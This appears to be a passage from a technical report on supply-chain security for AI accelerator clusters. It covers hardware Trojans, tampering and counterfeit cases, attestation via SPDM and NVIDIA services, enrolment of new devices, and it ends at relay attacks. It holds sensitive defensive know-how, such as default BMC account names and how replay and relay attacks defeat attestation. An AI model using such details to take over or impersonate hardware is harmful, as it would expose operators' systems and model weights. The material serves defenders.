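Electrical tests leave chips intact, but they can miss a Trojan that stays dormant during the test. Built-in self-tests compress a long series of results into one short value, and *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes how an attacker can design a Trojan whose incorrect results compress to the correct value.

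Another option is to detect a Trojan when it acts. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) proposes a checker between the processor and main memory that monitors which instructions the processor fetches. This kind of defence is only as trustworthy as the factory that makes the checker. An attacker there can also sabotage any detection circuits built into the chip, according to the 2015 paper.

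### Altered boards, fakes and leaked keys

There are known cases of tampering outside the chip. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, describe how the National Security Agency intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed surveillance implants and sent the packages on to their buyers. This is probably the clearest public example of a state altering hardware in transit, and it required no access to a chip factory.

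The best-known story about altered server boards is much weaker evidence. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to boards made for the server company Super Micro. Super Micro, Apple and Amazon all denied it, and Bloomberg did not show any of the boards.

Counterfeiters usually want money rather than access to the buyer's systems. In 2024, a US court sentenced a trader for selling counterfeit Cisco network equipment, some of which had ended up in US military systems. A counterfeit can be a security problem even if nobody meant it to be, since it may fail early or run firmware that the real maker never tested.

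Another case involves AI servers, although the alleged deception was aimed at auditors instead of buyers. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a former contractor admitted helping to divert servers with NVIDIA chips to China. Super Micro's co-founder denies the charges against him, and the company is not a defendant. According to Fox News, the indictment describes thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas displayed to fool the manufacturer's compliance staff. Before a government inspection, members of the group allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and reapply them to boxes and dummies. If the allegation is right, a genuine label is weak evidence that the machine carrying it is genuine.

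The SL5 draft's main defence against counterfeits is to buy only from sellers and manufacturers on approved lists. It also mentions the US government's Trusted Foundry programme, but private companies can use that only when they are contracting for the government.

Leaked keys are harder to notice than fake hardware because a copied key works just like the original. An attacker who has one device's secret can impersonate that device, while one who has the key that signs device certificates can create any number of fake devices that pass every certificate check. The maker then has to revoke the signing key and find another way to vouch for all the real devices certified with it.

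A 2023 leak shows how hard recovery can be, although it exposed firmware signing keys rather than device identities. Extortionists published files stolen from the computer maker MSI, including keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks a computer's first firmware against a key hash in the fuses. Owners of affected machines could not simply replace the hash.

### What a signed parts list can catch

Diamond and colleagues found that organisations typically accept a delivered computer without using any technology to check where it came from or whether anyone altered it. They built a prototype of such a check at NIST's cybersecurity centre, and NIST published it as SP 1800-34. It relies on platform certificates, each of which is a signed list of a computer's parts and is tied to a key inside that computer. The prototype included servers from Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Intel.

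Dell's version works as follows:

1. After assembling the server, the factory records its components.
2. The server's BMC creates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected hardware.
3. Dell signs a certificate that contains the public key and the list of components, and stores it in the BMC.
4. On delivery, the buyer's software checks Dell's signature and asks the BMC to prove that it has the private key. If either check fails, the software stops there.
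5. The software then takes a new inventory and reports any part that has been swapped or removed.

The fourth step prevents someone from copying a good certificate onto another server, which a paper label cannot do. The check also works without a network connection, so a buyer can keep new machines isolated until they pass.

The inventory is the weaker part because most components identify themselves by reporting a manufacturer, model and serial number, and a counterfeit could report the same details. The hard drives in the NIST project offered better evidence. Each had its own key and certificate from its maker, Seagate, and proved its identity by signing a fresh challenge. An accelerator with a device identity can do the same.

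A chip secretly added to a board may not report itself. Diamond and colleagues excluded anything a customer cannot verify electronically. A platform certificate also describes the machine as it was when the factory signed it, so it does not reveal earlier changes.

To simulate swapped parts when testing the prototype, the team gave Intel's software the data file for a different machine, then the wrong certificate, and both checks failed as they should. In another test, they changed the hardware of a virtual machine. They did not have anyone attack the system, so the results show that the software detects an undisguised mismatch, but not how well it would detect a forgery. Intel's software scanned components including processors, memory, drives and power supplies, but Diamond and colleagues do not mention accelerators.

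Authorised changes cause mismatches too. An owner can record them in an additional "delta" certificate, which matters mostly for spare parts.

### Seals, X-rays and firmware comparison

Tamper-evident shipping can help reveal tampering in transit. The sender closes each crate with numbered seals and sends the numbers and photographs to the buyer separately. Receiving staff check the seals against these records before opening anything. A broken seal is a good reason to reject a crate, but an intact one is weaker evidence that the hardware is unaltered, since a skilled attacker may be able to open and restore the seal.

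Sensors inside the machine are harder to restore to their original state after tampering. One laptop in the NIST project had a sensor that detected when its cover was removed. When the testers took the cover off, the laptop locked until an administrator unlocked it. It also stored a history of such events in its hardware.

The SL5 draft calls for physical inspection of critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. X-rays are most useful for boards, where an inspector with a trusted example can look for an extra component or unexpected wiring. The details inside a chip are too small for this kind of inspection. According to Dorschel and colleagues, X-ray methods either have limited resolution or need a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator.

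Comparing firmware measurements with reference values is practical to do on every device, but its reliability depends on where the reference values come from. A scanner in the NIST project used its first scan of each machine as the baseline for detecting later changes, so the baseline would include any firmware alteration made before delivery. Seagate avoided this problem by giving the project reference values for its drives directly.

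Unless a root of trust measures the firmware, altered firmware can still report the approved value. A technician can instead read the storage chip with external equipment, but this is impractical for 100,000 devices.

### How many accelerators to test

Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests should show that the host cannot read isolated memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the device rejects unsigned firmware. Their draft does not give a sample size. Testing a few devices may be enough to find a design fault, because every device has the same fault. Alterations to only some devices are much harder to find.

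Suppose a buyer receives 100,000 accelerators, 100 of them altered, and tests 300 at random with a perfect test. Each altered device has a 99.7% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 100 are left out is about 0.997<sup>100</sup>, or 74%. That gives the buyer a 26% chance of finding at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, the buyer has to test about 2,950 devices.

Real inspections miss things. If *N* is the number delivered, *K* the number altered, *n* the number tested and *d* the chance that the test recognises an altered device, the chance of finding at least one is roughly:

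P = 1 − (1 − *dn*/*N*)<sup>*K*</sup>

| Chance of recognising an altered device | Chance of finding at least one in 300 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26% | 2,950 |
| 70% | 19% | 4,200 |
| 50% | 14% | 5,900 |
| 10% | 3% | 29,500 |
| 2% | 0.6% | Out of reach: testing all 100,000 gives 87% |

The 70% row matches the seven out of ten that Puschner and colleagues found at 28 nanometres. But their method destroys the chip. At an assumed price of $30,000 per accelerator, 4,200 tests would destroy $126 million of hardware.

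Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that misses are independent. An attacker is more likely to make the same change to all 100 devices. If there is a 30% chance that the test cannot detect that change at all, a sample of 2,950 would reveal the alteration about two times in three, and no sample size could raise that above 70%. A test that relies on the same images would have almost no chance of detecting the lookalike cells that Dorschel and colleagues found, whatever the sample size.

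False alarms add to the work. A test that wrongly flags 1% of good devices would produce about 30 false alarms in a sample of 3,000, which on average contains only three altered devices. The buyer needs a second, more reliable test to tell the altered devices from the false alarms.

How many devices an attacker alters depends largely on where the attack happens. A change to a mask affects every chip printed with it, so it is best to have a few chips inspected very thoroughly, preferably by the maker. Someone who intercepts a truck may alter a single server, and a random sample of 3,000 from 100,000 would include that server only 3% of the time. Cheap electronic checks on every device therefore make more sense against interception, even if each check is less thorough. The buyer has to pick the devices for any sample, since a dishonest supplier would offer unaltered ones.

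Passing these tests makes a device acceptable for delivery, but the operator still has to enrol it before it can join the cluster.

### Would more suppliers help?

The SL5 draft recommends a diverse supply base where feasible, and other safeguards where the market offers too little choice. Accelerator buyers have too little choice, since NVIDIA dominates the market and TSMC makes the main accelerators for NVIDIA, AMD and Google. Buying from two of these companies protects against a flaw in one company's design, but much less against an attacker inside TSMC. The buyer would also have to adapt its training software to a second type of accelerator.

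For links between facilities, the draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, connected in series so that an attacker has to defeat both to read the traffic. If each supplier independently had a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that both were compromised would be 1%.

Accelerators from two makers would normally both have access to the model weights, so an attacker could steal the weights by compromising either maker. With the same 10% figures, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 19%. Using two makers is more useful against sabotage, because the operator can repeat part of a calculation on the other maker's chips and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences. It also keeps some machines running if one maker has to recall its product. For a company that worries mainly about theft, checking one supplier more closely may help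 more than adding a second.

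## How does one device prove what it is and what it is running?

An accelerator proves its identity and its firmware through attestation, by signing a report for a verifier to check.

RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), gives the parties standard names. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

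| Role | What it does | For an NVIDIA accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The accelerator |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce reliable evidence | NVIDIA, through its certificates |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | NVIDIA |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against the reference values and a policy | An NVIDIA service, or software the operator runs |
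| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | For example, a server that holds the key to encrypted model weights |

The relying party can add its own policy. For example, an operator might accept only accelerators it owns, even though every genuine accelerator of that model passes the verifier's checks.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for the result to reach the relying party. In the "passport" model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and can show it to several relying parties. In the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. The passport model requires less work from the verifier, but the result may be out of date by the time the attester uses it.

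### One attestation, message by message

Many data-centre devices produce their evidence through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF. The current rules are in DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), version 1.4. A full attestation goes roughly as follows, with the requester being the software that asks for the report:

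1. The requester and the device agree on a protocol version, capabilities and algorithms.
2. The requester fetches the device's certificate chain.
3. The requester sends a CHALLENGE message, and the device signs its reply to show that it has the private key.
4. The requester sends a GET_MEASUREMENTS message with a nonce, a fresh 32-byte random number, and asks for a signature.
5. The device replies with its measurements, a random number of its own and a signature.
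6. The verifier follows the certificate chain up to a root certificate that it already trusts, and asks the maker whether it has revoked any certificate in the chain.
7. The verifier checks the signature on the measurements and confirms that the nonce is the one it chose.
8. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values, applies its policy and issues a result.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an attacker could record a report from a healthy device, load altered firmware and send the old report whenever someone asked. An old report will not contain the new nonce, and the attacker cannot insert it without the signing key.

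The signature in step 5 covers the messages from step 1 as well as the measurements. If an attacker altered those messages to make the two sides choose a weaker algorithm, the device and the requester would have different records of the conversation, and the signature check would fail.

Measurements can cover read-only code, updatable firmware, hardware settings and the security version number used for rollback protection. SPDM also defines a "device mode" record, which can show whether the device is in a repair or decommissioned state, whether a debugger has control now, and whether one has had control since the device left manufacturing. This history is useful because an attacker could open a debug port, make a change and close the port before the next report. But a device doesn't have to support every part of the record.

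DMTF lets the maker decide what most measurement numbers mean. Measurement 5 could be the main firmware on one device and a settings file on another, so a verifier can't interpret a report without the maker's documentation or a machine-readable manifest.

### How measurements accumulate

A device can report each measurement separately or combine several in one register. SPDM uses the same rule for such registers as Caliptra, hashing the old value *R* together with the new measurement *m*:

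R′ = H(R ‖ m)

The register starts as a row of zeros as long as the hash, which is 48 bytes for the widely used SHA-384.

A toy version with two-digit numbers shows the effect. It puts *R* and *m* side by side to form a four-digit number, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. If the register contains 12 and the next measurement is 45, then 1245 divided by 97 leaves 81.

| Measurements, in order | After the first | After the second | Final value |
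|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 45, 30 (approved) | 12 | 81 | 79 |
| 12, 46, 30 (one item changed) | 12 | 82 | 82 |
| 12, 30, 45 (two items swapped) | 12 | 66 | 49 |

Either change gives a different final value. But an attacker who has changed 45 to 46 could easily cheat the toy hash by also replacing the last measurement with 27, which brings the register back to 79. With SHA-384, finding such a replacement would take around 2<sup>384</sup> attempts.

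To find out which item changed, the verifier again needs a log, and SPDM 1.4 has a message for requesting one. If the value computed from the log matches the value the device signed, the log is complete and in the right order, and the verifier can check each entry.

### NVIDIA's services and the GPU report

NVIDIA runs three online services for attestation. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) acts as a verifier. The Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service supplies signed files of reference values, which NVIDIA generates when it builds each release. The third service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to report whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate.

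NVIDIA has published few details of what happens inside the accelerator. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the process on NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation accelerator, partly by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's software.

Researchers found a chain of five certificates. The accelerator supplies two, one for its permanent identity and one for the key that signs reports. That key depends on both a secret in the chip and the firmware. The other three certificates, including the root, come from the driver, the host software that operates the accelerator. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier uses its own copy instead.

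The H100's report contains 64 measurement records and the version numbers of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware in the accelerator's flash memory. The verifier downloads the manifests for those two versions, checks NVIDIA's signatures on them and compares every measurement with the permitted values they list.

The verifier picks the manifests by version, so an old release can still match its own reference values. NVIDIA can withdraw a release by revoking the certificate on its manifest. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, users then have to switch to another version. Until NVIDIA revokes the certificate, an operator that wants to exclude an old release has to set a minimum version in its own policy.

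The verifier's result lists the outcome of each check. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines the fields, and Intel (2026) gives a sample for Blackwell accelerators from its own verification service, Intel Trust Authority:

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce match | True | The report answers this request |
| Report certificate chain | Valid, revocation status "good" | NVIDIA still vouches for the device's keys |
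| Firmware ID match | True | The certificate belongs to the firmware in the report |
| `measres` | Success | The measurements match the reference values |
| `secboot` | True | Secure start-up is on |
| `dbgstat` | Disabled | Debug facilities are off |
| `hwmodel` | GB100 | The chip model |
| `ueid` | A 48-digit number | The individual device |
| Driver version | 590.48.01 | The version used to find the driver manifest |
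| VBIOS version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | The version used to find the VBIOS manifest |

The device's certificate chain in the sample expires on December 31, 9999, so in practice NVIDIA can withdraw trust in such a device only by revoking a certificate. The certificates on the two manifests expire in 2027.

The word "driver" in these results is misleading. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that the accelerator still passed after they loaded a modified driver. A reply explained that the measurement covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the accelerator, but not the driver itself. Something on the host side has to check the driver, such as attestation of the CPU's confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host can't read. Intel likewise warns that attesting the GPU alone isn't enough for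 complete confidential computing.

Operators also depend on the availability of NVIDIA's services. Intel warns that if NRAS is slow, the nonce may expire before the attestation finishes, and that if NRAS is unavailable, Intel's service won't issue a result. Intel Trust Authority can use a local verifier instead, but this still needs manifests and revocation status from NVIDIA. On the completely isolated network that SL5 requires, the operator would have to import both and would not know of any revocations made since the last import. Even with a local verifier, NVIDIA remains the endorser and the source of the reference values.

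### Two formats for reference values

A verifier for a whole rack has to read more than one manifest format. NVIDIA publishes driver and VBIOS reference values for Hopper and Blackwell accelerators as SWID tags, an XML format for identifying software, according to its *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*. For network devices, NVIDIA uses the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), a compact binary format from the IETF.

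The CoRIM format is still changing. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* specifies draft 6 and warns that this may change once the format is final. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* shows that the format had reached draft 10 by early 2026.

### How AMD does it

SEV-SNP, AMD's confidential computing technology for server CPUs, ties the certificate to the firmware version. Because it is for CPUs, it is useful here as a comparison of methods, not as an alternative way to attest an NVIDIA accelerator.

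A verifier asks AMD's key distribution service for the certificate of a particular chip at particular security patch levels, as IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* describes. The certificate lists these levels, which are in effect the reference values. The verifier can compare them with the patch level that the chip's report gives for each firmware component.

For firmware, NVIDIA's verifier mainly compares hashes, while AMD's compares version numbers. With version numbers, the verifier can apply a simple policy, such as accepting level 8 or higher, and doesn't need a list of hashes for every release. But a version number doesn't identify the exact firmware image as a hash does, so the verifier relies on the chip to accept only firmware signed by AMD and on AMD to number each release correctly.

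AMD's Alveo accelerator cards use a fairly minimal form of SPDM. *SPDM Attestation*, from Xilinx (now part of AMD), lists five supported commands. These include GET_MEASUREMENTS but not the commands for fetching a certificate or sending a challenge, so an operator would need to get a card's public key some other way before checking its signed reports.

### Through the host or through the management controller

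A report can reach the verifier through the host or through the BMC. On the host route, software requests the report from the NVIDIA driver, which gets it from the accelerator. This route suits confidential computing because the virtual machine that will use the accelerator can request the report itself and then set up encrypted communication with the device.

On the BMC route, the operator requests measurements over the separate management network, so the request doesn't depend on the server's operating system. NVIDIA documents this for the switch tray of its GB200 rack, which contains the NVLink switches. The operator logs in to the BMC through Redfish, a standard management interface, and sends a nonce. The BMC then collects signed measurements from the five listed components: the BMC itself, the tray's CPU, a reprogrammable chip and two NVLink switches.

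A separate security chip on the tray, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), records the operating system's bootloaders and some start-up settings. Its signed reports are available only through the tray's operating system, so an operator who relied on the BMC alone would miss them.

A compromised host or BMC can't forge a report without the device's key, but it can withhold one. It could also forward the nonce to a genuine device elsewhere and return that device's answer. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require a secure link between the evidence and the device it describes. The operator can check the reported identity against its own records, which would expose an answer from a device it doesn't own. To catch a swap between two of its own machines, the operator also needs a record of where each device is installed.

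A verifier that didn't choose the nonce can't tell whether a report is new or an old recording. On the GB200 switch tray, someone using the operating system's commands can leave the nonce out, and the BMC then generates one. HPE also makes the nonce optional when its management controllers fetch measurements.

### What a valid report establishes

A valid report proves that a holder of a certified key signed approved measurements after the verifier generated its nonce. The holder could be an attacker who extracted the key from the original chip.

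The nonce shows when the device signed the report, but not when it took the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may have collected the values long before signing them, for example at start-up. Some SPDM devices can't take new measurements while running, and under DMTF's rules the requester must get such a device restarted to obtain fresh ones. If an attacker exploits a bug to take over the firmware after start-up, and the device measures firmware only as it loads, its next report will still contain the approved values.

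A report can become outdated right after the device signs it, because the device's state may change. More frequent reports reduce how long a detectable change can go unnoticed, but they don't help with changes that the measurements don't cover.

Approved firmware can also have flaws. A matching hash confirms that the device loaded the image the maker built, including any bugs. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit or publicly available code. A report on audited firmware is therefore better evidence than an equally valid report on firmware that nobody outside the maker has examined.

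Firmware measurements also don't reveal changes to the circuit. The two-cell backdoor that Dorschel and colleagues designed would not change any firmware file, so the hashes would stay the same. An altered circuit could interfere with the measurement itself.

Finally, the report describes the accelerator's firmware and settings, not its workload, so it would look the same whether the accelerator was training the operator's model or running a stolen one.

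### When a device fails

A device can fail attestation without having been attacked. Some Hopper accelerators can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working. This repair changes the measurements, and NVIDIA warned that drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognise the change as legitimate. Genuine, working accelerators could therefore fail attestation until the operator updated the driver.

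Even rare false failures are a problem for large operators. If a check wrongly fails one good device in 10,000, an operator with 50,000 accelerators will see about five false failures each time it checks them all. The Trusted Computing Group points out that large AI machines have almost no spare capacity and need nearly every component to work. This may tempt operators to record failures without acting on them, but the group warns that attestation has no effect on security unless the verifier can grant or withhold something. One reasonable compromise is to withhold keys and sensitive work from a device that fails, then look for known causes, such as a memory repair, before replacing it.

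## How is a new device admitted to the cluster?

A genuine accelerator with approved firmware passes attestation in any data centre, including a competitor's. Before assigning work to a new device, the operator also has to confirm that it bought that particular device, take control of it and give it credentials that the rest of the cluster accepts. These steps make up enrolment.

### From the loading dock to the first job

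A careful operator admits a server in roughly this order:

1. Staff connect the server to a quarantine network, where it can reach only the enrolment systems.
2. The operator compares serial numbers with the purchase order and the shipping record.
3. The verifier checks the maker's certificate for each device that has one, and the device proves that it holds the matching private key.
4. The enrolment system installs the approved firmware.
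5. The server restarts, and its devices attest to what they are now running.
6. The operator records which device is in which slot, server and rack.
7. The operator's own certificate authority issues credentials for the server.
8. The scheduler can now send jobs to the server, and the key management system can release secrets to it.

The operator issues credentials late in the process because other machines will trust whoever holds them. It updates the firmware before attestation because a server may have spent months in a warehouse and arrive with an old release. The update overwrites evidence of what was on the device at delivery, so an operator that wants to keep this evidence has to collect a signed report before the update as well as after it.

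The open-source NVIDIA Infra Controller (NICo) automates much of this sequence. NVIDIA's *NICo* describes it as software for the company's cloud partners and other operators of very large AI sites, and NVIDIA's *Key Capabilities* lists the GB200 NVL72 rack as a supported system.

The operator first fills in a table of expected machines, according to NVIDIA's *Ingesting Hosts*. Each entry contains the server's chassis serial number, the network address of its BMC, and the BMC's factory username and password. NICo admits only machines in this table. When a listed BMC appears on the management network, NICo logs in, takes an inventory and replaces the factory password. It then upgrades any host firmware below the minimum version, matches the server with its data processing unit (DPU) and installs the DPU's operating system. Attestation through the host's TPM is optional. Finally, NICo compares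 the hardware with the expected configuration, optionally runs hardware tests, and adds the server to the pool of available machines.

NVIDIA's design principles for NICo include that "the machine is untrustworthy" and that machines must become ready after racking without human intervention. People therefore have to make their decisions earlier, when they fill in the table and set the approval rules. A mistake in the table or the rules automatically applies to every machine that follows.

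### Trusting the first measurement

For host attestation, NICo's verifier judges a machine against the first approved measurements from that type of machine, rather than against reference values from the server's maker. NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation* calls this approach "trust on first use". Its weakness is that it assumes the first machine arrived unaltered, which is part of what enrolment is supposed to establish.

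The approach can still catch an attacker who altered one server out of hundreds, since that server would differ from the first, unless the operator approves every machine in advance. *Ingesting Hosts* tells operators to do this as a normal step, with a command that permanently approves all machines. *Measured Boot Attestation* gives almost the same command, describes the result as "accept anything" attestation and advises caution.

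That command also records only four of the TPM's measurement registers. In NVIDIA's example from a Dell server, two of the four contain only a marker between start-up phases. The command omits the register that records whether the host checks signatures on the software it starts (Secure Boot), and in the example this check was off. A stricter operator would approve one carefully inspected machine of each type, include more registers and investigate any later machine that differs.

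These measurements cover only the host's start-up. NVIDIA notes that the DPUs have no TPM and that the method is unsuitable for monitoring other firmware, so accelerators need the separate attestation described earlier.

NVIDIA left one decision to a person. Someone must download the TPM maker's root certificate from a reputable source and install it by hand so that NICo can check that a TPM is genuine. If attestation fails, NICo withholds the certificates that the host needs for further communication, and the host retries every minute for up to ten years. Armada's *Hardware Attestation* describes a similar rule in Bridge, another provisioning product, which issues a machine identity certificate only after attestation succeeds.

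### The maker's identity and the operator's

The maker's certificate and the operator's credentials correspond to two kinds of identity in IEEE's *802.1AR* (2018), a standard for identifying devices on a network. The maker provides the Initial Device Identifier (IDevID) and stores it so that nobody can modify it. A network administrator can then create one or more Locally Significant Device Identifiers (LDevIDs). Each LDevID is bound to its device, so an attacker can't feasibly forge it or move it to another device without the private key behind the binding.

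The maker issues the IDevID at production, without knowing where the device will end up. Pfaff's *Secure Device Identity Profile* points out that the IDevID therefore can't include details such as network names and addresses, whereas an LDevID can. An operator could use an LDevID to state that a server belongs to a particular cluster.

An operator needs both the maker's identity for a device and one it issues itself. Without the maker's identity, the operator would have no good grounds for issuing its own, since a counterfeit could request a certificate as easily as a genuine device. If the operator relied on the maker's identity alone, an attacker could buy a genuine device of the same model and try to join the cluster with it. The operator can also revoke its own credential and issue another the same day if the key leaks, while the maker's identity is meant to last as long as the chip.

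Google's servers combine the two. Each has a Titan security chip with a unique key, which equipment on the manufacturing line endorses as genuine. Google's internal certificate authority then issues a separate machine credential. Google (2024) explains that it encrypts this credential so that Titan will decrypt it only if the machine has started the intended software. If the operating system's kernel turns out to have a flaw, Google issues new credentials tied to the corrected version and revokes the old ones. A machine that still runs the flawed kernel can't decrypt its new credential, so it can't take part in the cluster. Google also routinely replaces machine keys and certificates, according to its infrastructure overview (Google, 2024).

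In both Google's design and NICo, the operator's credential belongs to the whole server, but one server or tray can contain many devices with their own manufacturer-issued identities. In a GB200 switch tray, for example, the devices that attest have separate keys, and NVIDIA provides a certificate chain for each. A valid server credential therefore doesn't show that all the accelerators inside are the ones the operator enrolled. To check this, the operator needs to compare each device's attested identity with an inventory of individual devices.

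In the NIST project, Diamond and colleagues used acceptance testing to establish an authoritative list of assets. It is safer to build such a list from the supplier's signed records and use a scan only to check it, because a first scan would record an already swapped device as legitimate.

### Taking over from the factory or a previous owner

New servers come with well-known default accounts. NVIDIA's *Adding New Machines to an Existing Site* gives the usernames as "root" for Dell, "USERID" for Lenovo and "admin" for some of NVIDIA's own systems. Anyone who can reach a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) and knows the default password can take control of it before the operator does, which is one reason to connect new servers to a quarantine network first.

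NICo replaces each BMC's factory password with one shared across the site. This is convenient, but a single leak would expose every BMC there. NICo manages the passwords for the host's start-up firmware (UEFI) separately for each device. It also blocks access to the BMC from within the host, so a customer who rents the server can't use that route to change the BMC's settings.

The owner has to control which software the device will accept, as well as its passwords. In the OpenTitan root of trust, the maker provisions the chip only at manufacture, while a separate stage installs the owner's secrets and lets the owner endorse an identity for the chip. According to documentation from Open Se Cura, an open-source hardware project, this second stage can happen at the factory or later, when the device changes hands. Caliptra's owner key has a similar purpose, so an operator that never burns the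 hash of its key into the device has not fully claimed it.

Used hardware needs more work because a previous owner may have left extra accounts, certificates or Secure Boot keys, and changing one password doesn't remove them. A leftover Secure Boot key is especially dangerous because the host would still accept software signed with it. The operator should reset the settings, install its own keys and then confirm the result by attestation. According to Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation*, the attestation service for its Azure cloud checks both the lists of trusted and revoked software signatures and the keys that can change those lists.

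Fuses can't be reset, so before buying used accelerators, an operator should ask the maker whether the root of trust can accept a second owner and whether the first owner has to authorise the transfer. Requiring that authorisation makes stolen devices harder to use, but it could prevent an honest buyer from using the devices if the first owner has gone bankrupt.

### What large operators have published

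Google and Microsoft have described how they admit machines to their general fleets, and Apple has described how it admits machines to a service that runs trained models. None of these accounts is about a cluster dedicated to training.

Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) sets out a signed policy for each individual machine. For every root of trust in the machine, the policy lists:

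- its unique hardware identity and the root certificate that vouches for it
- the firmware version it should be running
- the measurements it should report for each start-up stage
- its physical location in the machine

Google's job scheduler can challenge a machine, compare its answers with a signed policy, and send work only if they match. The machine stores the policy itself, so the scheduler doesn't depend on a central database during the check. The signature prevents the machine from altering the policy, and a revocation number prevents it from presenting an old one.

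When a machine fails, Google's repair system first tries to reinstall its software automatically. Google reports that most failures come from bugs in software rollouts, and it stops a rollout if failures start to rise. Microsoft responds more cautiously. If a host arrives from the factory with a security misconfiguration, Azure blocks all communication with it and opens an incident. The host can join only after staff have analysed the cause and corrected the problem. Automatic repair returns machines to service sooner, but it can erase traces of an attack unless the system saves them first. Microsoft reports that thousands of Azure hosts go through maintenance every day, so fully investigating each failure is practical only if failures are rare.

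Apple's published process is the strictest. It applies to the servers behind Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the factory takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. After delivery, several Apple teams compare data from independent sources while an outside observer monitors them.

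Ernst & Young's *Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) includes Apple's description of how it issues a certificate for a server. Each server must pass five checks, and people from three separate teams must take part before an offline certificate authority signs a certificate. One signing session may cover thousands of servers, so a software toolkit runs most of the steps. The toolkit also checks that the authority has issued no certificates outside these sessions. Ernst & Young concluded that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026, but did not evaluate physical security at the outside data centres that Apple uses.

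Few operators could copy all of this, because Apple designs the chips and has the factory's records. In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google Cloud, using NVIDIA accelerators, which is closer to an ordinary AI company's position. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger that lists all the Google hardware in the service and prevents entries from being removed unnoticed. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A similar ledger could work for a training cluster, although Apple uses this one only for running models.

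### A genuine accelerator with the wrong serial number

Suppose a server arrives with eight accelerators, seven of which match the shipping record. The eighth is a genuine device of the right model, but its serial number is not on the record and its firmware is two releases old.

| Check | Result for the eighth accelerator |
|---|---|
| Chassis serial number and BMC address | Pass, because the server itself is the expected one |
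| Hardware model | Pass |
| Maker's certificate and revocation status | Pass |
| Measurements against the maker's reference values | Pass, if the maker has not withdrawn the old release |
| Operator's minimum firmware version | Fail |
| Device identity against the purchase and shipping records | Fail |

The maker's evidence can't reveal the wrong serial number because reference values describe a type of component rather than an individual one. NVIDIA, for example, uses a single set for both NVLink switches in a GB200 tray. NICo's table of expected machines wouldn't reveal it either, because the table identifies the server by its chassis and BMC. A policy like Google's would reveal it if the policy included the accelerator's identity. The firmware check may leave no lasting warning if the enrolment system installs the new firmware version and continues.

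The two failures together do little to show whether the device was swapped innocently or inserted by an attacker. The server builder may have replaced a faulty accelerator with an older spare and forgotten to update the record. But an attacker inserting a device would also have reason to choose one with old firmware, because its flaws are publicly known.

The operator should keep the server in quarantine and save a signed report and the device's logs before updating anything. It can then ask the supplier about the replacement, using contact details from the contract, not the paperwork in the crate. A good answer would include a signed correction to the parts list and explain where the original accelerator went. The operator should also check whether the missing serial number has appeared in another server.

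If the explanation holds up, the operator can update the firmware, restart the device, attest it again and correct the inventory before issuing credentials. Otherwise, the operator should return the accelerator. The decision is harder when the explanation is plausible but the old firmware has a flaw that could let an attacker's changes survive the update. A clean report after the update would then be weak evidence that the device is safe, and for a cluster that holds valuable weights, replacing the accelerator is probably worth the cost.

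At an assumed $3 per accelerator-hour, delaying this server's admission costs $576 a day, and delaying a full rack of 72 accelerators would cost about $5,200 a day. The operator should therefore decide in advance who can approve an exception, and that person should not be someone under pressure to get the cluster running.

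## How do proofs about single devices add up to trust in the whole cluster?

Suppose a training job is about to start on 10,000 enrolled accelerators, and the verifier has just received a valid report from each one. The operator now knows that 10,000 genuine devices with approved firmware answered within the last few minutes. The reports don't show that these devices share a network, or that they are the ones about to receive the model weights. A genuine accelerator in another building could have supplied one of the reports while an unprotected machine occupies its slot in the cluster.

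### Relay and substitution attacks

In a relay attack, a compromised machine passes off a genuine device's fresh report as its own. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a version in which the attacker's machine also reads the client's data before passing it on to the genuine service. The client gets the expected result, so nothing seems wrong. Data from a training run could leak in the same way while the model improved normally.

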